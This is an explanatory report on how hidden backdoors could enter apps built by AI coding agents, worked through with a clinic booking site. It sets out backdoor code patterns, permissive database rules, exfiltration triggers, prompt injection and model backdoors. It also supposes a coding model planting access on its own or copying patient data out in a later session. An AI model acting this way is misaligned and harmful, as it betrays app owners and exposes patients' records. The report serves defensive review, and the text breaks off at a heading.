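# Hidden backdoors in websites and apps built by AI coding agents

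## How AI agents build web apps, and what counts as a backdoor

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for writing files, running commands and deploying software. Platform companies such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 sell the use of these agents to people who want a website or app and often cannot program. The customer (the app owner) describes the app in ordinary language, the agent writes it, and the platform company often hosts it. The app's end users, who are members of the public, then enter their names, phone numbers and payment details.

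Concern about hidden access in software predates AI coding agents. *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (Wysopal and Eng, 2008) singled out web applications as attractive targets because firewalls usually let web traffic through and the applications often hold valuable data. Coding agents change who writes the code. A hidden route to users' data could come from the model, the company that runs it, an outsider who steered it, or whoever trained it, and the owner would see the same working website in every case.

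### From a prompt to a live site

A small clinic might want patients to book appointments online. Its manager opens an app builder and asks for a site where patients can sign up, pick a free slot and get a confirmation email, and where staff can see the day's appointments.

A language model only produces text, but some of that text can be a request to use a tool, such as writing a file or running a database command. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes how this helps programmers, since the agent can run its own code, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. Lovable's agent can work this way for up to ten hours on a single message, though most messages finish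 much sooner. Users can ask for a plan first, but Lovable and Replit both default to a build mode that changes files directly.

The agent keeps the app's data in a database made up of tables. As Lovable explains to its customers, each row is one record and each column is one detail about it. The clinic needs a patients table (name, phone number, date of birth, notes) and an appointments table (patient, clinician, time, reason for the visit). It also needs row-level security, which is a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. One rule would let a signed-in patient read only her own appointments. According to Lovable's *What does the Supabase integration actually do for me?*, the agent can generate the tables and these rules together. Replit's agent also creates databases and defines their structure from requests in plain language. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026),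 a test of how well models build whole web apps, gives an idea of how much database access this work takes. It lists eleven database tools, including one that runs any command in SQL, the language of database queries, and another that changes the structure of the tables. Others fetch the last day's logs or return warnings about missing row-level rules.

The agent writes two kinds of program around the database. Browser code runs on the patient's phone and draws the calendar and the forms. Server functions run on the host's machines, where the patient can't see them, and would send the confirmation email. In Lovable's tutorial on building a customer-management tool entirely by prompting, the owner asks for a job that emails a summary every morning at seven. A clinic might want the same for its appointments.

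Much of the code will come from dependencies, which are existing third-party code that an app downloads and runs. A booking calendar is likely to be one. Lovable's *npm packages* explains that owners don't install packages themselves. They name one from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, or describe a feature and let the agent pick. A manager who asked for "a calendar" may not know that a package came with it. Lovable says it cannot guarantee the security of third-party code and advises owners to look at download counts and recent maintenance.

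The clinic's app also needs a key for its email service. Keys are passwords that programs use with one another. When researchers tested several app builders for *From Prompt to Product* (2025), Replit's agent sometimes stopped to ask for a key and explained how to get it, and the user followed the instructions and entered it. The most powerful credential in such an app is usually the service key, which gives full access to the database, bypassing its row-level security. A server function may legitimately need it, for example to show staff everyone's appointments.

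Finally, the manager publishes the app to a live address. Lovable offers a security scan before publishing and an editor where the owner could read the source code.

| Step | What the agent can read or change in the clinic's project |
|---|---|
| Planning | The manager's messages, existing code, outside web pages, and other projects in the same workspace where permissions allow |
| Database | Both tables, their contents, and the rules on who may read them |
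| Browser code | Every page and form that patients use |
| Server functions | Emails, scheduled jobs, and whatever else happens to a booking after the patient presses the button |
| Dependencies | Which outside packages run inside the app, and in which versions |
| Keys | The code that uses each key, even where the harness hides the key itself |
| Publishing | The files that go live and the sign-in settings |

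Few of these steps need the manager's approval. In Lovable's settings for its built-in database and hosting, the permissions to read the database, change its structure and rules, add data, configure sign-in and read logs all default to "Always allow", which means no review. An owner can switch any of them to "Ask each time". Vyskočil and colleagues doubt that such prompts would work for long, because they think most developers would eventually give in and choose "allow all". They did not measure this, and their judgement concerns programmers, who at least understand the prompts.

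### How many apps, and who reads the code

In November 2025, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said people were building 100,000 new products a day on that platform alone, as Çıtak reported in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (2025). By June 2026, The Next Web reported a total of more than 50 million projects, with about a million new ones each week. Sacra, an investment-research site, cites a company figure of more than 70 million by September 2026.

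All of these numbers come from the company and include projects that people started but abandoned. Traffic is a better guide to exposure. The Next Web's figure of 720 million visits a month averages about 14 per project, and presumably a small share of the apps receives most of them. Still, customers use the platform for human-resources systems, online shops and customer databases, all of which hold other people's personal details.

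Nobody appears to have measured how much of this code the owners read. The closest evidence is Lovable's own *Build Economy Report*, which Sramana Mitra summarised in July 2026. It says that 80% of Lovable's users are non-technical and 66% come from outside the technology sector, from fields that include healthcare. Lovable shows users every change as a comparison of the old and new file, with a summary, but a clinic manager who has never seen a database rule learns little from being shown one. Some projects do later reach people who can judge the code, when an engineering team takes over a first version that a founder built, a pattern that Sacra describes. Replit warns its customers that AI-generated code still needs security review, especially around sign-in, database queries and secrets, which are probably the parts that a lay owner is least able to judge.

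The owner of a generated app, such as the clinic's, also has no reference copy to compare it with, whereas someone who downloads a well-known program can check that it matches everyone else's. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026), researchers gave the same prompt to Lovable, Replit and a third builder, v0, three times each and got nine distinct projects.

### Backdoors, flaws and the tests that separate them

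A software backdoor is a deliberate, undisclosed way into a program or its data that bypasses the program's stated access rules. A flaw is an unintended weakness that may give the same access. Suppose any visitor to the clinic's site can download the whole patients table. The gap is a flaw if the agent forgot a row-level rule, but a backdoor if somebody arranged for the rule to be missing, and the code could be identical in both cases. Accidental gaps of this kind are common enough in deployed apps to need separate treatment. Older work on software security suggests three tests for telling backdoors from flaws: intent, concealment and usefulness to a particular party.

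*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that the implementer knows about, that the end user does not, and that compromises the security the user believes the system has. To formalize this, the paper models a system as a finite state machine, a set of states with transitions between them, and compares the version the developer has in mind, the version that actually runs, and the version the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an accidental vulnerability is present only in the version that runs.

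They also break every backdoor into four parts, which are easy to picture in the clinic's app:

- an input source, such as an ordinary web request to the booking page;
- a trigger, such as a check for a secret word in that request;
- a payload, the code that then skips the login;
- a privileged state, in which the sender can read every patient's record.

When code openly connects a trigger to a payload, Thomas and Francillon treat intent as settled. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone writes a check for a secret word by accident. When the connection depends on something that looks like a bug, they call it a deniable backdoor and concede that nobody can distinguish it from an accident on technical grounds alone. In 2003 someone tried to slip such a change into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Wysopal and Eng recount that the added lines seemed to check whether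 a process had full privileges, but one line used a single equals sign instead of two, so it granted those privileges.

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which calls deniable backdoors "bugdoors", gives some indication of how common they are. Of 521 security advisories sampled from public package collections, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. An ordinary mistake is therefore the better first guess when a weakness turns up, although a well-made bugdoor would go unnoticed among the other 83%. The eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analysed were all open and undeniable, but deniable ones may be missing from that sample because it includes only backdoors that were detected.

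Concealment matters because plenty of deliberate access is legitimate. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) asks whether a mechanism subverts the purposes its maker disclosed to the owner, and whether it runs without the owner's consent. His example is a router with a built-in maintenance password unknown to its owner. By this standard, a support login that the platform company describes in its terms and the clinic has accepted is not a backdoor, regardless of what the patients think of it. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on backdoor detection, uses the term more broadly, counting forgotten debugging access as an "unintentional" backdoor rather than as a flaw, as the stricter definition would.

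The usefulness test corresponds to Zdziarski's last requirement, that some undisclosed party can control the mechanism or reach what it collects. Code that quietly copies the patients table for later collection meets this requirement, but code that wipes the table without anyone controlling it is malicious and not a backdoor. Usefulness is often the most practical of the three tests as evidence, because a reviewer can see who is able to use the code. Anyone who finds a missing access rule can exploit it, whereas a function that opens only to a secret word is useful only to people who know the word. The test can mislead, though, because an attacker who wants deniability may well prefer the missing rule even though others can use it too.

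A software backdoor sits in the app, whereas a model backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the model's input. A model with such a backdoor might write sound code for most customers but leave out the row-level rule whenever the request mentions a clinic. A model backdoor doesn't necessarily lead to a software backdoor, and an ordinary model can still write a software backdoor when somebody's instructions lead it to.

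### Four possible culprits

These definitions depend on the developer's intent, and in a generated app it is unclear who the developer is. Thomas and Francillon suggest settling doubtful cases by searching the version history for the person who made the change. In the clinic's project, the history would mostly lead back to the agent, whoever was behind the change. Wysopal and Eng trace backdoors to people with legitimate access to the code, intruders on the systems that store or distribute it, and subverted development tools, such as a compiler that adds something while it translates the program. These categories overlap for a coding agent, which is both an author with legitimate access and a development tool.

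So "the builder" can mean at least three parties, and an outsider can act through any of them. Vyskočil and colleagues make similar distinctions in their list of risks, which includes an agent that acts on intentions nobody gave it, a vendor that can read every prompt and file, and prompt injection, where someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if its user had written it.

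| Culprit | Possible motive | Means | Later access it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A goal that it picked up in training and that nobody intended | Writes the opening unprompted | A later session on the same project, or a person or server acting for it |
| The platform company | Commercial use of the data, a dishonest employee, a government order | Controls the harness, the model's standing instructions and often the hosting | Hardly any, if it already runs the database |
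| An outside attacker | Theft, extortion, resale of patient records | Prompt injection or a malicious dependency | A computer that sends requests to the opening or receives the data |
| Whoever trained or altered the model | Espionage, or theft across many apps at once | A model backdoor, or a general habit of unsafe code | A way to find the affected apps, then a computer to reach them |

The last column rules out more cases than the others do, because a model doesn't stay connected to an app it has finished. It runs when the harness sends it text and stops when it has answered. The published booking site is ordinary code on a server, and it works the same whether or not the model that wrote it still exists. Some apps call a model while they run, for instance to summarise a patient's notes, but that model receives only what the app sends it and can't read the rest of the database unless the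 code lets it. A secret opening is therefore useless until a person, a server or another agent session uses it.

The agent session is the least familiar of these, and it requires no break-in. If the manager comes back in a month to change the colour of a button, the harness starts the agent on the same project. Under Lovable's default permissions, that session may read the database, which by then holds real patients' records. The model can see those records without a backdoor, but it would need some way to get them out. If the plan dated from the first session, the model would also need some trace of it in the code or chat history to resume it.

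## Where hidden access could sit in a generated app

Hidden access could sit in seven places in the clinic's booking site, from the login page to the hosting settings. Four are openings that stay inactive until someone sends the right request: an exception in the login check, an unexplained administrator account, a database rule that lets everyone read, and a service key in the browser code. Watching the app for a year might not reveal any of them. The fifth is code that copies data to an outside address. It creates traffic every time it runs, so someone watching the running app can catch it without reading the source code. The last two places, dependencies and settings outside the code repository, can hold either kind of hidden access.

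### A login check with an exception

Suppose the clinic's staff have a page with the day's appointments. A server function fetches them, and before it does so it checks who is asking:

```js
function maySeeAppointments(user, code) {
  if (code === "clinic-7788") return true;
  return user !== null && user.role === "staff";
}
```

The second line is the backdoor, and the third is the real rule, which lets in only signed-in staff. When a stranger with no account sends a request to the function's address and includes the code `clinic-7788`, the function finds no signed-in user and runs the check. The code matches the one on the second line, so the check returns `true` before reaching the third. The function then queries the database for today's appointments. Because it uses the service key, the database applies no row-level rules, and the stranger receives every patient's name, appointment time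 and reason for visiting.

When the receptionist opens the same page, her request contains no code, so the second line does nothing and the third lets her in. A patient who tries the page is refused, as she should be. Every test the manager is likely to think of therefore passes.

This line has Thomas and Francillon's four-part structure with nothing disguised, and they would treat the intent as settled. That conclusion may be a little hasty for generated code, since an agent could write such a line to test its own page and never remove it. *CWE-912*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), includes hard-coded accounts among the shortcuts that developers build to save themselves work. The owner would want the line removed whether it was planted or left over from testing.

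The opening gives access to whatever the function can fetch, which here is the appointments but could be the whole database. It leaves one line in the source and, once somebody uses it, a successful request in the logs with no signed-in user. Someone who reads the function is most likely to notice it. MITRE's *CWE-798*, the entry on hard-coded credentials, explains that tests from outside tend to miss fixed logins because the account is usually visible only in the code. As a partial remedy, MITRE's entry on hidden functionality suggests running the app while recording which code executes, then closely inspecting whatever never ran. In the clinic's function, that would be the `return true` on the second line, provided the tool records each branch and not only each line.

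### An administrator account that nobody recognises

A backdoor can also be an extra account that works through the normal login page. In a clinic's app, for example, the agent might create staff accounts for the manager and the receptionist, plus a third that belongs to no one at the clinic. Its password might be written into the code, or someone outside the clinic might simply know it. Anyone with the password can sign in like a staff member and see every patient's record.

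MITRE describes a traditional case in which a product ships with a default administrator account and the same simple password in every copy. Anyone who learns the password can enter every installation, and a worm, a program that spreads by itself, could do so automatically. Generated apps differ from one another, but a model that wrote the same password into thousands of them would recreate the problem. The culprit wouldn't need to keep a list of passwords for different apps, but discovering the shared password in one app would expose all the others.

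An extra user account is the easiest form of hidden access for an owner who can't program to catch. It appears in the app's list of users, where she can notice a person who doesn't work for her.

The list of users won't always reveal hidden access, though, because an app also has to store who counts as staff. Supabase hosts databases that Lovable's builder can connect to, and its guide *Row Level Security* describes two places to store such details. Users can edit `raw_user_meta_data` but not `raw_app_meta_data`. If the clinic's rules check for "staff" in the editable one, any patient can give herself staff access, even if the list shows no strange accounts. Removing someone's privileges may also be delayed. Supabase warns that a signed-in user's token contains her details, and a rule that reads the token will use the old details until it refreshes.

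### A database rule that lets everyone read

In many generated apps, the browser code requests rows directly from the database, with no server function in between, so the database has to control who may see what. Supabase runs PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, which makes two checks on each request. Grants determine whether a role (a category of database user) may read or change a table at all. Row-level policies determine which rows the request may access. Supabase suggests thinking of a policy as an extra condition that the database adds to every query.

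The role depends on the key that comes with the request and on whether anyone has signed in. Supabase's *API keys* gives this scheme:

| Key in the request | Signed-in user | Database role | Do row-level rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable key | No | `anon` | Yes |
| Publishable key | Yes | `authenticated` | Yes |
| Secret key (the service key) | Makes no difference | `service_role` | No |

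Here are two policies for the clinic's appointments table, in which `patient_id` holds the user number of the patient who booked:

```sql
-- Correct: a patient reads only her own appointments
create policy "Own appointments" on appointments
for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = patient_id );

-- Permissive: anyone reads every appointment
create policy "View appointments" on appointments
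for select to anon, authenticated
using ( true );
```

The database tests the condition after `using` on each row and returns the rows where it is true. `auth.uid()` is the ID of the user making the request, so the condition in the correct rule holds only for that user's own bookings. In the permissive rule, the condition is simply `true`, so it holds for every booking.

If a stranger who never signed up copies the publishable key from the page and requests every row of the table, Supabase gives the request the `anon` role because it comes with that key and no signed-in user. The grants probably let it through, because on existing Supabase projects a new table in the default `public` schema starts with every privilege granted to all three roles, and writing policies doesn't remove those grants. If the correct rule is the only policy, no policy covers `anon`, so PostgreSQL denies access to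 every row by default and the stranger gets an empty list. If the permissive rule also exists, the stranger gets the whole table.

A patient who has signed in gets the whole table too, even though the correct rule covers her. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database joins ordinary policies with OR. For each row it therefore evaluates:

(this patient made the booking) OR (true)

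which is true whoever made the booking. The correct rule is still in place and still reads well, but it no longer restricts anyone's reading. A reviewer who finds it and stops there will be wrongly reassured. PostgreSQL also has restrictive policies, which it joins with AND, but a developer has to ask for them explicitly.

In this example, strangers can only read bookings, because both rules say `for select`. A permissive rule on updates or deletions would let them change or delete bookings too.

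The rule `using ( true )` can be legitimate. The clinic probably wants visitors to see which slots are free before they register, and an open rule on a table of free slots is the normal way to allow that. A reviewer would need to check whether the table holds anything private.

There are other ways to get the same result without an open rule on the table:

- Someone can switch row-level security off for the table. According to PostgreSQL, the policies stay defined and the database ignores them, so a list of policies would look correct.
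- A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, skips the rules of the tables beneath it by default. Supabase advises developers to create views with a setting called `security_invoker`, which makes the view obey those rules.
- A "security definer" function runs with the privileges of whoever created it. In a part of the database that the app exposes to the web, outsiders can call such a function and get data that the rules would deny them.

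All of these leave a lasting trace in the database's definitions, and often in the project's files. But browser code usually requests only the current patient's appointments, so the page looks right even if the database would return everyone's. To find the problem, somebody has to query the database directly, once without logging in and once as a second patient. Supabase recommends writing a test for each table that tries reading, adding, changing and deleting data in this way. The test has to check what comes back, because when a policy hides a row, the query returns nothing rather than an error.

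Agents leave permissive rules by accident too, so finding one says little about intent.

### A service key in the browser

A key in a site's page source may be harmless. The publishable key is meant to be visible in the browser, and it gives access only to what the grants and policies allow. The service key, which Supabase now calls a secret key, bypasses the policies. If the service key is in the page, any visitor who extracts it can read and change every record in the clinic's two tables.

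A few letters in a setting's name can determine whether a secret key is exposed. Web frameworks use the name to select which settings to copy into browser code, and in Supabase's examples the names of public settings begin with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. If an agent gives the secret key a name with that prefix, the build tool will include the key in the files that every visitor downloads. MITRE treats this as the outbound variety of hard-coded credentials, in which a front-end program contains the password to the back-end system.

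Supabase's current keys make the mistake easier to see because secret keys start with `sb_secret_` and publishable keys start with `sb_publishable_`. The older keys, which Supabase is retiring by the end of 2026, are long strings that begin with `eyJ` whether they are public or secret, so a nontechnical owner could hardly tell them apart.

Supabase also refuses requests that carry a new-style secret key and come from a browser. It detects browsers by how the sending program identifies itself in the request, and the company says an attacker can still use a leaked key from other tools. The refusal is more useful as a warning of mistakes. If a page accidentally relies on a new secret key, it will fail as soon as the manager tries it, so the mistake should be found early. With an older key, the page would work and give nobody a reason to check.

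Security researchers, curious patients and criminals could all notice the key, since it sits in public files. Once someone has copied it, deleting it from the code doesn't help, so the owner has to replace the key.

### A function that copies form data to an outside address

When a patient presses the booking button, a server function saves the appointment and sends the confirmation email. One more line in that function could send her name, phone number and reason for visiting to an address unrelated to the clinic. MITRE gives a similar example, in which a payment function authorises a credit card and then emails the card number to the function's developer.

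This form of hidden access exposes fewer people's data than an open database rule does, because it captures only what patients submit after the code goes live, unless the code also fetches earlier records. But nobody has to return to the app to collect the data, since the code sends it to the outside address automatically. That address belongs to somebody, so it is the best clue to who is responsible that any of these forms leaves behind.

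Who could notice the extra request depends on where the line sits. If the line is in browser code, the patient's browser makes the request, and anyone who opens the network panel built into every major browser while submitting a form can see it. If the line is in a server function, the patient's browser contacts only the clinic's site, and the extra request leaves from the host's machine. The platform company could see that request if it keeps such records, and a reviewer could find the address in the code. A simple check is to book an appointment under an invented name and list every outside address that receives data.

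The list will rarely be empty. An email service needs the patient's email address to write to her, and a payment company or visitor-statistics service may also belong on the list. The owner needs to match each address on the list to something she asked for. If a statistics service receives the reason for a medical visit, she should ask why, even if a respectable company runs it.

*Embedded Malicious Code*, from GCVE's public database of software vulnerabilities, recommends a detailed review of all the code once any malicious code is found, because a serious attack needs only a line or two, and those lines could be almost anywhere.

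### A dependency or build step that adds code later

The clinic's booking calendar probably came from npm, and it will depend on other packages. Code in all these packages runs with the same access as the code the agent wrote. A package in the browser can read whatever patients type on a page that loads it, and one in a server function can read the data and keys that the function uses. Either one might let an attacker in or send data out. MITRE's *CWE-507* calls such a package a Trojan horse, meaning software that does something useful but also contains hidden code that breaks its owner's security policy.

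A bad package can act as early as installation, because npm packages may run a script on the computer that installs them. A package called bowee did this. According to GCVE's record, its version 1.8.4 downloaded a file from a remote server, ran it and opened a backdoor. The advice in the record was to treat any computer that had installed it as fully compromised and replace every key stored there. A generated app's packages are usually installed on a temporary computer at the platform company, and that computer holds the agent's working files and perhaps some keys.

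The other point is inside the finished app. Before the app is published, a build tool combines the agent's code and its dependencies into a few files for the browser, called a bundle. The bundle keeps its copy of a bad package even after npm removes the original. This is why, after one npm package was compromised in September 2025, the instructions GCVE reproduces were to update the package, clear stored copies and rebuild any browser bundles from scratch. A clinic that published its site while the package was compromised and never rebuilt it would still be serving the old bundle. Other registries are affected too. CVELogic's *CWE 506*, a collection of vulnerability records, includes a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a framework for building AI applications, that an attacker published on the Python registry PyPI on May 11, 2026.

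A build step, a command the host runs while preparing the app for publication, can also add hidden access without any package. It can fetch a file from elsewhere and put it into the bundle, even if that file isn't in the repository the owner reviews. Some programs also assemble code while they run. MITRE notes that attacks in such code won't appear in the baseline, the reference version that a reviewer would check.

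JavaScript projects normally include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, so an owner can check whether her app ever used a compromised one. Many projects share the same packages, so a backdoor in a popular package is the most likely of the seven to be found by someone with no connection to the clinic. Outsiders won't come across the clinic's own server functions this way, because no other app has them. In the September 2025 case, npm removed the compromised version within the day. The clinic's manager would still have to hear about the backdoor.

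### Settings outside the code repository

A reviewer could read every file in the clinic's repository and still miss a backdoor, because part of a running app is in the database and the accounts that manage it.

A database trigger is an instruction that the database carries out whenever a row changes. Supabase's *Database Webhooks* describes triggers that send a message to a web address each time an app adds, changes or deletes a row. The message contains the entire row and, after a change, the old version as well. An ordinary use is creating a customer in a payment system when somebody registers. If the address belonged to an outsider, the same feature would send them each new patient record, whether it was entered through the booking form or on the receptionist's screen.

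The owner can create a trigger through a form in Supabase's dashboard, and an agent can create one with a database command. Neither method has to leave a file in the repository. Lovable's default permissions let its agent change the database's structure without asking, which presumably includes creating triggers.

The trigger's definition stays in the database, where anyone with sufficient access can list it and read the address it sends data to. If the trigger carries a service key, the key is also in the definition and will appear in any exported copy of the database. Records of individual messages are kept for much less time. The component that sends the messages keeps responses for six hours by default, according to Supabase's *pg_net* documentation. An owner who becomes suspicious on Monday can therefore see where the data would go, but probably not how much was sent over the weekend.

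Scheduled jobs run automatically in the database at set times. Supabase's *Cron* explains that they can run as often as every second or as rarely as once a year, and can execute database commands or contact a web address. The clinic may have one for its morning summary. An unwanted job could send out the whole patients table, including old records, whereas a line in the booking function would not. It could also restore an access rule that somebody had deleted, so a permissive rule that keeps coming back is a reason to check the scheduled jobs.

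Supabase keeps scheduled jobs in one table and their run history in another, which makes them easy to list. But according to the documentation of pg_cron, the underlying scheduler, a job runs with the permissions of the user who scheduled it, and users see only their own jobs. A reviewer with a limited database account could therefore get an empty list and conclude that nothing is scheduled. Someone who watches the app's traffic for a week would very likely miss a job that runs once a year.

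Access tokens are credentials that let a program manage the project rather than use the app. Supabase's management interface can retrieve the project's keys, so anyone with a suitable token could fetch the service key and read everything without leaving a trace in the app's code. Old keys pose a similar risk. When an owner creates new keys, Supabase leaves the old pair working until she disables it separately, so someone who copied the old service key in the project's first week could still be using it. All the keys are on one settings page. The page doesn't show who has copies, but the owner can disable any keys the app no longer needs.

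A deploy hook is a web address that makes the host rebuild and republish the app when someone sends it a request. The hook alone gives no access to patients' data, but an outsider who can also influence what goes into the build, for example through a dependency that the project doesn't lock to a specific version, can use it to choose when the new code goes live. A deployment that nobody at the clinic requested would appear in the host's deployment history.

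The platform company and an owner who knows the settings pages exist are best placed to notice hidden access in any of these settings. An engineer who takes over the project with only the repository would have trouble noticing it, however good she is at reading code.

### How the Common Weakness Enumeration classifies these forms

Security tools and reports often label their findings with CWE numbers. The broadest entry for deliberate backdoors is CWE-912, hidden functionality, which covers anything undocumented that users and administrators have no obvious way to reach. CWE-506, embedded malicious code, sits beneath it and contains CWE-507 for Trojan horses and CWE-510 for trapdoors. MITRE's *CWE-510* defines a trapdoor as hidden code that responds to a special input by giving access without the normal security checks. The second line of the clinic's login function fits this description.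 Hard-coded credentials, CWE-798, belong to a different branch, with narrower entries for passwords (CWE-259) and cryptographic keys (CWE-321).

| Form in the booking app | Closest entries |
|---|---|
| Login check with a fixed code | CWE-510, and CWE-798 for the code itself |
| Unknown administrator account with a fixed password | CWE-798, more exactly CWE-259 |
| Database rule that lets everyone read | None of these; it falls under ordinary access-control weaknesses |
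| Service key in the browser | CWE-798 |
| Function that copies form data | CWE-506 or, if the purpose is unclear, CWE-912 |
| Malicious dependency or build step | CWE-506 or CWE-507 |
| Undisclosed trigger, job or deploy hook | CWE-912, or CWE-506 if it looks malicious |

The two branches treat intent differently. An entry for hard-coded credentials applies whether the programmer was careless or dishonest. MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* covers only code that "appears to be malicious in nature", so a reviewer can apply the label without proving intent, but not to a weakness that looks innocent. MITRE adds that malicious code can probably often be described in terms of ordinary weaknesses, but that nobody has investigated this closely. If somebody deliberately left the clinic's appointments table open to everyone, a report on the app would list it under the same number as if an agent had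 left it open by mistake.

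## What the platform company can already reach, and the rules that bind it

A company that hosts an app's database can read the records in it without hiding anything in the code. If the clinic's manager accepts Lovable Cloud, Lovable's built-in database and hosting, the company runs the backend, holds the service key and stores the source code, so a secret login would give it little extra access. Patients' main protections from the company are contracts, the law and the company's controls on its own staff.

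### Who holds the keys

Lovable gives an app's owner two ways to store its data. The first is Lovable Cloud, where Lovable owns and manages the Supabase project behind the app, according to Supabase's *Identifying Lovable backend* (2026). The project doesn't appear in the owner's Supabase account, and she gets neither the service key nor a direct address for the database. The second is to create her own Supabase project and connect it to Lovable, which gives her both.

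The app's server functions have the service key under either arrangement. Lovable's *Secrets* lists it among the values that Lovable supplies to them automatically. Nobody can view a saved secret again on Lovable's settings page, but a server function has to read the key to use it, so whoever writes the function's code can use it too.

Connecting her own Supabase project therefore gives the owner more control, but Lovable still receives whatever data the connection makes available under the permissions she grants. Supabase hosts the database whether or not she connects her own project.

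Other platforms also keep customers' data on systems they control. Every Base44 app runs on Base44's shared infrastructure, according to the cloud security company Wiz. Replit keeps its data with Google Cloud and uses server-side encryption, which means the host's systems encrypt the data and decrypt it when the app needs it. This protects patients if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but not if someone can query the running database.

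| | Lovable Cloud | Owner's own Supabase project | Everything moved out of Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service key | Lovable; the owner gets no copy | The owner, and the server functions | The owner and her new host |
| Patients' records | Lovable, on infrastructure from a provider such as Supabase | The owner and Supabase; Lovable as far as the connection allows | The owner and her new host |
| Source code and build chats | Lovable | Lovable | The owner has the code; Lovable may keep old copies and the chats |

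### What the company's staff may read

Lovable's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September 15, divides a project's data into two kinds. "Customer Content" covers the owner's prompts, code, files and configurations. "Your Users' Data" covers what the app collects from the people who use it, including form submissions and database records. Lovable may train its models on customer content but does not train them on end users' data. Trained staff may also review customer content to check a model's quality or diagnose failures. According to Lovable's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the training is a change for Free and Pro customers, who can opt out. Business and Enterprise data stays excluded by default.

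The category a patient's details fall into seems to depend on how they reach Lovable. Details she enters in the booking form are end-user data, but if the manager pastes the same booking into the chat to ask why the confirmation email failed, they appear to become customer content, which includes prompts and attached files. An owner who can't read code is quite likely to ask for help this way.

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) is broader than its privacy policy. Customers grant the company a perpetual licence to use their "Customer Data" for its business purposes, and the definition includes data that they "host" through the service. On its own, that definition could cover the patients table. But the privacy policy overrides the licence where the two conflict, so the ban on training with end users' data should hold.

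Lovable limits staff access by role to people who need it, reviews that access periodically and keeps central logs. Its security team might discover from those logs that an employee had opened the clinic's records. The policy does not promise owners access to the logs, so the clinic would depend on Lovable to check them and report what it found.

Business and Enterprise customers get stronger commitments. Under Lovable's data processing agreement, the *Auftragsverarbeitungsvertrag* (2025), support staff may enter a customer's environment only with the customer's approval. Customers can also ask to see auditors' reports on the company's security controls. These reports are evidence that the controls exist and work in general, but they can't show that nobody looked at a particular patient's record.

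### When the owner moves the app elsewhere

An owner can move her app off Lovable, but she has to do it in parts. Customers on any plan can copy the source code to an outside repository. The copy includes the files that define the database's structure but none of the patients' records, so Lovable tells owners to export the database and stored files separately. Moving only the database leaves behind sign-in, file storage and server functions. Lovable supports moving the whole built-in backend only to Supabase, hosted either by Supabase or on the owner's own machines.

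An app can also run on another company's servers and still depend on Lovable. Its AI features and its connections to outside services may continue to run through Lovable until the owner replaces them. Lovable describes a hybrid arrangement in which another host publishes the app from a shared repository while Lovable's agent keeps editing it. The clinic could then move every patient record away from Lovable, and Lovable's agent could still change the code that handles those records.

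Lovable has a reason to want a backdoor only after an app has moved completely off its platform. Once the database and functions run elsewhere with new keys, and the agent no longer edits the code, Lovable has no ordinary way to access new bookings. Hidden code in the exported app could restore that access. This would be risky, since an outside engineer is most likely to read the code during a move.

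### How a public identifier opened private Base44 apps

In July 2025 Wiz found a way into private apps on Base44, which the website company Wix had recently bought. Owners could restrict an app to invited people who signed in through their organisation's own login system, an arrangement known as single sign-on. Wiz got past the restriction in four steps:

1. The researchers copied the app's identifier, a string of letters and digits. It wasn't secret, because Base44 put it in the app's web address and in the path of a public file.
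2. They found a public page that documented Base44's internal web addresses. One address registered a new user and another confirmed the user's email, and neither required the caller to be signed in.
3. They sent the identifier to the registration address with an email and password of their own, received a one-time code by email, and sent it to the confirmation address.
4. They now had a verified account on an app that was supposed to accept only invited users, and they logged in through its normal page.

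Base44 did not check whether an app allowed registration. Wiz confirmed the bypass on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots and systems for personnel records. An attacker could easily have found more of these apps, because custom web addresses for Base44 apps all pointed to the same server name and the login pages contained recognisable text.

Wiz reported the flaw on July 9 and verified the fix the next day. Wix said it had found no evidence of abuse but was still investigating. Wiz suggested that owners check their records for unusual registrations from before the fix.

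The flaw was in the platform, not in the customers' code. An engineer could have read every line of the clinic's repository without finding it, and the patients would have remained exposed. The missing check affected every private app, and a single correction fixed them all without any owner having to republish. If the same weakness had been in each app's generated code, the repair would have depended on thousands of owners hearing about it.

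Nothing in Wiz's account suggests that anyone planted the flaw.

### Eleven weeks of readable projects at Lovable

A later exposure at Lovable lasted much longer, from February 3 to April 20, 2026. During that time, any signed-in user who had the link to a public project could read its source code and the owner's conversation with the agent. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to a change in the company's own systems that accidentally restored this access. Lovable had intentionally allowed it at first, then removed it during 2025. The company said private projects and Lovable Cloud were never affected.

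Many owners thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished app, but it also opened the project behind the app. Every project on the free plan was once public by default, and new projects on all plans became private by default only in November 2025.

Sifted reported that a user had read a project's full chat history, which the user said included people's names, email addresses and dates of birth. Screenshots appeared to support the claim. The exposed code was also a risk because some of it might have contained a service key.

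Researchers first reported the problem on February 22 to HackerOne, which sorts vulnerability reports for Lovable. HackerOne closed that report and the later ones because Lovable's instructions still described the access as intended. Eight weeks later, somebody complained in public, and Lovable fixed the problem within two hours. Base44 fixed its problem less than a day after the first private report, so most of the difference in repair time came from whether the report reached somebody who could act on it.

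The exposure may also have lasted longer than Lovable's dates suggest. According to The Stack, the researcher who went public said the company had fixed the flaw for new projects but "never patched it for existing ones".

### What the contracts leave to the owner

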